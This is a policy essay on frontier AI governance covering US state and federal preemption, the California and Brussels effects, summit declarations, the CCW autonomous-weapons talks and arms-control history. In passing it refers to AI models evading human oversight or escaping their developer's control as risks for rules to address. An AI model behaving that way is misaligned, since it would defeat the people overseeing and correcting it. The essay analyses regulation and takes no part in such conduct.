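Supporters of a federal ceiling want to avoid a patchwork of up to fifty state laws, an argument Representative Scott Peters made in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Without a ceiling, large states can also set rules for developers and customers nationwide who can't vote there. A ceiling gives industry a reason to accept stronger federal duties. State laws stay in force unless Congress acts, so anyone who wants uniformity has to offer the states' defenders something in return. The FRONTIER Act's audits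 and emergency orders look like such an offer.

The first argument for a federal floor is that Congress moves slowly. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States have also given Congress ideas. Much of the FRONTIER Act's audit section matches, almost word for word, the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. The ten-year moratorium would have kept Illinois from enacting those audit requirements.

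A ceiling also makes the whole country depend on federal enforcement, so it risks the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss saw in mortgage lending before 2008. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but they could enforce only the rules and thresholds that federal officials set.

Avoiding duplicate reports doesn't by itself justify a federal ceiling. New York's law already lets its regulator accept a report made under an equally strict federal rule if the developer sends the state a copy. The Illinois Senate's version has a similar provision, but only for federal rules that also require equivalent audits. The better argument for a ceiling is that it trades state rules for federal ones, and the strength of that argument depends on what the federal law contains. The July bill with a ceiling would give the country stronger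 rules on most points than the three states have now, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules and replaced them with little.

A floor is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. One state might allow 15 days for a report but require developers to report near misses as well. A court that compared only the deadlines would find the state's deadline preempted, but a court that compared the laws as a whole might uphold the state's law.

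Congress had not resolved any of this by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record stored in September, lists no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to two committees the same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which makes a federal floor more likely to pass there, but President Trump could veto it.

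### Moving away or staying out

Developers can't escape the state laws just by moving their headquarters. New York's Act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer would also have to give up its customers there. California, New York and Illinois produce about a quarter of American output. A company with $2 billion in American sales that left all three might lose around $500 million a year to avoid an audit and fines of a few million dollars.

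Companies have threatened to leave strict markets more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. No leading developer is known to have moved its headquarters because of a frontier safety law, but these laws are so new that this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a stricter one.

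Developers have withheld products from Europe. In 2024 Meta, citing unpredictable regulation, announced that it would not release models there that handle both images and text. Its main concern was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts, so the case is little evidence of how developers respond to safety rules. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected. It returned once OpenAI had made changes, including a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data.

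A company has the strongest incentive to withhold a product from a strict market when it sells little there but faces fines based on its worldwide sales. A developer with $1 billion in worldwide revenue, $20 million of it from Europe, could face an EU fine of $30 million and might reasonably stay out. Europeans would then go without the product but would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

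### Chinese developers and foreign data centres

American export controls are the clearest recent case of developers using geography to get around a rule. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries, because the controls applied to the hardware and not to remote access.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses remote access to these chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown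 threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule, so the estimate needs some caution, but it suggests that remote access was very important.

These companies were avoiding a trade restriction rather than a safety test, but a government that limited training only on its own territory would face the same problem. The United States took about four years to close the gap, even though one American company, Nvidia, designed most of the chips. A country with no such supplier would have much less power to restrict what its developers do abroad.

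### When strict markets raise standards elsewhere

Differing rules can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's limits on car pollution. American law let California, with federal permission, set stricter limits than the federal ones, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers had already designed cleaner cars for California's large market, so they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere.

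This arrangement lies between a floor and a ceiling. Other states can choose California's rules or the federal ones, but they can't write a third set, so manufacturers face at most two standards. Congress could similarly let one state go further on AI and let the rest copy it. But the federal government can revoke its permission, as Congress and President Trump did in 2025 for several of California's newest vehicle rules.

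The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar pattern across borders in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argued that a jurisdiction can set standards for the world when it has

- a large market;
- regulators able to enforce its rules;
- the political will to make the rules strict;
- a target that can't easily move away, such as consumers;
- products that are cheaper to make to one standard than to several.

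European rules can spread because companies apply them everywhere or because other governments adopt them. There are signs of both in AI. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks three state laws amount to a national standard because it expects frontier developers to operate the same systems nationwide. A separate Illinois bill would have let a developer meet part of its safety-plan duty by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice. But copying can also weaken rules. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and moved closer to California's law.

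Bradford's last condition matters a great deal for frontier AI. Training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, so safety training done to satisfy European rules will probably benefit users everywhere. Filters, privacy settings and release dates are much easier to vary by country. Anyone in the world can read a safety framework that California makes a developer publish, but confidential incident reports reach other jurisdictions only if officials share them.

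Developers can avoid rules on training by relocating more easily than they can avoid rules on sales. They can't take their customers with them, so a rule that covers everyone selling in a rich market is hard to escape. But they can move a training run to another country, or rent chips there, to avoid a rule that covers only local data centres. Rules on sales don't fully address catastrophic risk, because a model can escape or help build a stronger one before anybody sells it. Strict markets have the least influence over a developer that keeps its most dangerous model for its own use in a country with no rules about it.

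## Negotiating records: what consensus produced in international forums

An international agreement could cover a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, but only if the developer's host state accepts it. Many forums that discuss AI decide by consensus, so Underdal's law predicts that their agreements will go no further than the most reluctant state accepts. Negotiating records show how one delegation holds an agreement to that limit when a hundred others disagree.

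### How one objection changes a text

Consensus differs slightly from unanimity because nobody votes. The chair asks whether any state objects, and silence counts as agreement, so states often let through texts they dislike.

A state that objects rarely has to reject the whole text. It can ask to have the words it dislikes put in *square brackets*, which mark them as not agreed, and add a weaker alternative beside them. The brackets come off only when every state consents, so the states that want the stronger wording have to concede something to get it.

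Delay works because conferences have a fixed end. A state that is content to leave without an agreement can refuse to accept the agenda and use up days its opponents need. By the last night, the majority must choose between a weak text and no text.

Negotiators often give up the stronger verbs and nouns last. States that "negotiate" a "protocol" are writing a treaty, while states that "elaborate" an "instrument" might be writing voluntary guidelines. The softer words let both sides agree without settling their dispute, so they will have the same argument at the next meeting.

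### Four AI summits

The AI summits that began at Bletchley use a looser rule than consensus. The host circulates a declaration and each state decides whether to sign, so no state can stop the others from issuing it. But a host that wants both the United States and China to sign still has to write something both will accept.

| Summit | Dangers named | Main promise | Who signed and who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
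| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm, including from misuse and loss of control | Study the risks together and develop national policies | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | Work on thresholds for those risks, with proposals ready before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign |
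| Paris, February 2025 | Market concentration, threats to reliable information, energy use | Make AI sustainable for "people and the planet" | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the US and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources; security in general terms | "Industry-led voluntary measures" and wider access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the US, China, Russia and Britain |

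The number of signatories nearly tripled, but the promises on catastrophic risk almost disappeared. The Seoul ministers had wanted proposals for danger thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The Seoul promise eroded even though no government formally withdrew it.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned at the summit against heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, noted that the declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures fitted the Trump administration's positions. India may have written it that way to bring the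 Americans back, but it also had its own reasons to put access to AI ahead of safety, and France had wanted investment. The texts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The summits' scientific work has lasted better than their promises. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition in 2026. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to keep nominating people.

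### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest test of consensus concerns *lethal autonomous weapons*, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty designed to let its parties add protocols on particular weapons. The parties first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

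In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At a review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, so the conference extended the group's talks instead. When the group met in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda and the experts had to continue informally.

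In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines work on the same draft. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. By September 2025, 42 states considered it good enough to start negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states did, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

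But support from 70 states did not settle the text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still had brackets in its first sentence. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a clause it had already accepted.

Even the definition of the weapon changed. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, urged states not to weaken or narrow the current definition. The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing but avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

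The lawyer Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the old wording, a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery wasn't part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or computer in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could help find a target. Compromise wording can therefore broaden a rule as well as weaken it, and it can hide a disagreement that will return when somebody has to apply the rule.

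Observers judged the September report differently. Sari called it a significant breakthrough because states had agreed on elements of an instrument at all. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and supports a treaty, considered it heavily watered down. These views are compatible, since the report could be weaker than the previous draft and still be the first of its kind.

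States also voted on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind aren't binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its yearly resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. All of them except North Korea are parties to the CCW, where any one of them could still block the same proposal.

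### The review conference of November 2026

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Before anyone could discuss this, Russia started a dispute about who was allowed to speak. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted any state to be able to stop them if they became "politicised". *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, because of this dispute, two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants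 of war ended without adopting their agendas in the week before the review conference. The United States objected to Russia's conditions, so the two opponents of a treaty were not working together on everything. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too.

By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The mandate then weakened through the rest of the week. This sequence comes mainly from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

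| When | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets throughout, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
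| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |
| Saturday, just before 5 a.m. | States agree to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. The majority could offer the phrase as a concession, but Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. If that is true, every concession after Thursday was useless until the majority gave up the word "negotiate". NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the final mandate runs until 2028 and commits nobody to binding rules. It also requires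 consensus again, so Russia and the United States each keep a veto over any outcome.

The record shows much less about the American position. Both countries had said they preferred voluntary guidelines, but the last-hour objections Løvold describes came from Russia. Under a consensus rule, a state that agrees with the objector can stay quiet and avoid blame, so outsiders can't tell whether the United States would have blocked negotiations on its own. The final sessions were also closed, and Løvold relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the changes in wording are better evidence than the reported motives.

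Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties could have adopted Schialer's mandate. If nearly all of the campaign's 98 states are parties and would have voted for it, the mandate would have passed easily. The resulting treaty might still not have restrained Russia or the United States.

### Military summits, a European convention and two UN bodies

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, where each state chooses whether to endorse the result. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and the United States and China did not. All three texts were voluntary.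 Support shrank as the texts got more specific, although the change of US government probably mattered as well.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, did produce a binding treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Negotiators got this far partly by narrowing what the treaty covers:

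- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside it altogether.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures".

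A frontier model that a company uses only for its own research could fall under the third exemption and, depending on its home state's choice, the fourth. A government that wanted to use such a model for cyberattacks could rely on the first or second. The convention may do a lot for people whom a public authority treats unfairly, but it offers little protection against catastrophic risk. Unlike the summit declarations, it is binding, so legal force is a poor measure of how much protection a text gives.

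The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The following month the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected all attempts at centralised global control of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly could appoint the panel over US opposition, but it can't make US companies hand over any data.

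### What consensus is good for

Defenders of consensus can reply that a rule matters only if the states it is meant to restrain accept it. The United States, Russia, China and India are all parties to the CCW, and each is more likely to obey a protocol it has agreed to than one that others imposed. Consensus also keeps these states talking while their governments and interests change.

In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to prohibit laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them on any scale. The United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol. But the weapon was easy to give up because the ban was narrow and armies could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already in use on the battlefield. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's observation that the convention has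 passed no new law on weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, since its last protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Weak agreements can also become stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer asked states to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on particular chemicals. The Montreal Protocol set those limits two years later. Its parties must first seek consensus on cutting those chemicals faster. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all parties. The agreement could therefore start with modest duties and be strengthened later without every member's consent.

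The AI summits also began with a weak text, which then became weaker. It helped the ozone talks that scientists could measure the damage, that a handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and that those companies were developing substitutes they could sell. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no safer product that would earn them as much as frontier models.

### Treaties made without the objectors

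States that lose patience with consensus can negotiate elsewhere. Løvold argued after the November conference that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to do this, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already called for a parallel process. Three earlier treaties show what supporters might gain and lose.

| Treaty | Why its supporters left | How states adopted it | Parties | Major states outside |
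|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | The CCW restricted landmines in 1996 but didn't ban them | A conference of willing states, led by Canada | About 160 | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | The CCW wouldn't agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban | A conference of willing states, led by Norway | About 110 | US, Russia, China, India, Ukraine |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | General Assembly vote of 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | More than 110 | US (signed but never ratified), Russia, India |

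The first two treaties were much stronger than anything the CCW had offered. They also changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. The United States has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991, and the last American company that made cluster bombs stopped in 2016. That restraint gave way under pressure when the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Since 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty.

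Consensus has occasionally helped states that wanted stricter rules. In 2011 the United States and other large producers proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only some cluster munitions. States that had already joined the full ban objected because the protocol would have made the remaining weapons look legitimate, and the proposal failed. Strict states can use a veto to block weak rules, provided they have a stronger agreement to fall back on.

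The Arms Trade Treaty kept most of the text its supporters had worked out while seeking consensus, and the vote only removed three states' power to block it. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that stays out at first may still join later. Russia also abstained and still hasn't joined.

These examples make a stronger case for leaving a consensus forum over autonomous weapons than over frontier AI. A country that clears its minefields protects its own people even if China keeps its stockpile, but a country that regulates its own developers gets much less protection if the most dangerous model is in California or Beijing. A treaty without the United States and China could still set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets. That would matter if the members included the EU, Japan and India, but it would do little about a model that nobody sells.

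### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, faces this choice in 2027, when the country takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India. Burnham first proposed a global AI deal in September 2026, presenting Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November it got a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

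- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

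These aims return to the dangers named at Bletchley, which were mostly left out at New Delhi. No government is likely to object to the first or the fourth as they stand. The third is more likely to meet objections, because independent experts would need access to private laboratories in the United States and China. If a draft appears with brackets around "independent", or with developers "encouraged to consider" outside checks, the Compact is being weakened as Schialer's mandate was.

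Burnham's announcement left open how states would adopt the Compact. The G20 normally works by consensus, but in November 2025 its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to issuing one. Britain could likewise have the Compact adopted over a single country's objection. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, and a Compact that either rejected would leave some of the most capable developers uncovered.

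Britain could take a middle course between these options, modelled on the Montreal Protocol. It could seek consensus on the four aims and a short list of duties, such as reporting any model that escapes its developer's control, and then let a large majority tighten the duties later. The United States and China would probably refuse a rule that let the G20's 17 other countries restrict their companies. They might accept a rule that required both of their votes and most of the others', which would at least stop Russia or any other single country from blocking an improvement they both wanted.

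Britain's timetable weakens its position. Burnham wants international principles agreed before a British AI bill, so a government that delays the Compact also delays regulation in Britain. Setting a date for the bill that doesn't depend on the G20's decision would remove that incentive to stall.

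## Historical comparison: arms control and scientific cooperation in crises

If governments agree on rules for AI, they will have to keep to them even while quarrelling over other things. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem for decades, and the United States still has it with Russia and China. Crises stopped some of their cooperation on weapons and science, left some of it untouched and occasionally led to new cooperation.

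### After the invasion of Afghanistan

In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place.

Carter still thought SALT II served American interests, so he wasn't withholding it to punish the Soviets for invading Afghanistan. But ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, and he was already struggling to get those votes before the invasion. A few days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted a report against the treaty by 10 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Some senators doubted that the United States could check Soviet compliance, partly because it had lost its listening posts in Iran in that year's revolution. The treaty failed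 mainly because it was losing domestic support, and the invasion sped up that loss.

The treaty's limits lasted long after it had lost its chance of ratification in the Senate. Each government said it would respect them as long as the other did, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Both broadly kept to the main numerical limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

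Scientific exchanges suffered from *linkage*, the practice of making cooperation on one subject depend on behaviour in another. President Jimmy Carter cut official exchanges with the Soviet Union to punish its invasion of Afghanistan. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars over the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, though it let individual scientists keep travelling. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan let a US-Soviet agreement on space research lapse because of martial law in Poland. Such exchanges are tempting to cut because the cut is widely noticed and the side that makes it loses little in the short run.

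The two countries carried on regardless with one project, Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system they were building with Canada and France to pick up distress signals from ships and aircraft. The system's first Soviet satellite was launched in June 1982, and that September it helped rescuers find three people after a plane crash in Canada. Any country that left would have put its own pilots and sailors at risk.

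### Treaties that were already in trouble

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The main cause of the withdrawal was doubt about compliance, which came before the conflict over Ukraine. American officials dated the first tests to about 2008, six years before Russia annexed Crimea. Neither side still had inspectors who could have helped to settle the doubt.

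The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and left in November 2020. Russia left a year later because the remaining members, many of them American allies, wouldn't promise to withhold their pictures from the United States.

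New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side's territory. It lost them in stages:

- In March 2020 both sides stopped inspections because of the pandemic.
- In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, complaining that sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling.
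- In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and cited Western support for Ukraine, which was open linkage.

The pandemic ended inspectors' access, and the war kept them out. Russia promised to stay within the limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did, but President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

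This looks like the informal arrangement that followed SALT II, but it is harder to check. SALT II mainly limited launchers, which satellites can count. New START also limited warheads, and satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile.

### Channels that China cut over Taiwan

China has used linkage against the United States twice in recent years. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and drugs. One of the cancelled meetings was about preventing accidents between ships and aircraft, which are more likely when tensions are high. The military talks resumed after a summit in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended newer arms control talks, which had been held once, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

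A channel can also fail without anyone cancelling it. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister. China declined the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for it.

### What began in a crisis or survived one

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate more closely. During the crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters had taken nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. The line, known as the "red telephone", was an encrypted telegraph link, as CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) points out. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock, so they would soon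 have noticed a failure.

The same summer, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958 but had got stuck on how many inspections to allow inside the Soviet Union. They solved this by banning only the tests that each side could check from outside. That left out underground tests, which seemed to need inspectors and went on for decades. The crisis gave leaders a reason to settle, but they already had years of technical work to draw on.

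Cooperation on the International Space Station survived the invasion of Ukraine because the partners could not easily run the station without one another. The Russian section has engines that keep the station in orbit, while the American section supplies much of its electricity. In July 2022 the American and Russian space agencies agreed to fly each other's astronauts, and Russia later committed itself to the station until 2028. Europe could more easily stop working with Russia on its ExoMars rover, because the launch could be postponed. The rover was due to travel to Mars on a Russian rocket and lander in 2022, but the European Space Agency suspended the mission that March and ended the partnership in July.

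### How long agreements last

Like the AI laws that governments reversed, these cases are famous partly because of how they ended, so they can't show how often cooperation fails.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer avoided this problem in 2005 by counting exits from multilateral treaties in general. He found about 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 from more than 5,000 agreements. Most of those agreements had several members that could have left, so withdrawal was uncommon. But the treaties covered subjects as different as postal services and fishing. A simple check for nuclear arms control is to take every bilateral treaty or agreement in which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces or tests.

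| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Expired, but both sides kept observing it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew to build missile defences |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Since 1990 | Took 16 years to ratify |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Since 1990 | Took 14 years to ratify |
| SALT II | Never | The Senate didn't vote |
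| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew after a dispute over compliance |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| START II | Never | Russia abandoned it when the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, then it expired |

Six of the eight agreements that took effect have lasted about 15 years or more, and neither withdrawal was a response to a sudden crisis. Crises did more damage before ratification. They helped to stop the ratification of SALT II, and the Russian parliament put off ratifying START II after American air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and again during the Kosovo war in 1999. Many AI laws have likewise faced their most serious problems before taking effect.

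Ten agreements between the same two countries can't support a general failure rate. Nor does survival prove that an agreement was strong, because states can easily keep a treaty that requires little of them. Virginia Page Fortna tried to address that problem in a 2003 study of ceasefires after wars between states by accounting for how hard each peace was likely to be to keep. Ceasefires with stronger provisions, such as demilitarised zones and joint commissions to settle disputes, tended to last longer. This suggests that design matters, though ceasefires are very different from limits on training AI.

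### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed technical risks and global governance, but did not hold a second round that year. In July, China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping still agreed in November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement required no inspectors, data or further meetings, so China had nothing to suspend, but it also gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

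Trump and Xi agreed in principle on new AI talks in May 2026. In Washington that September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

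The American war with Iran did not prevent any of this. The United States and China both said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. The crises that cut US-China channels in 2022 and 2024 were over Taiwan, where the two countries oppose each other directly.

A near miss may have helped bring about the new channel. Days before the summit, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. CCTV News said an officer reviewed the report just in time. Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says the ship was Chinese and supposedly bound for Iran, and notes that neither government has connected the episode with the channel. The timing is weak evidence that one led to the other, especially since the leaders had already agreed in May to talk. But such a channel could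 be useful in a similar case, since a call to Beijing might have cleared up what the ship was carrying.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked when the dialogue would first meet, referred the reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

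Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated it as the November round or met privately around the same time. China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither a separate round nor the incident channel.

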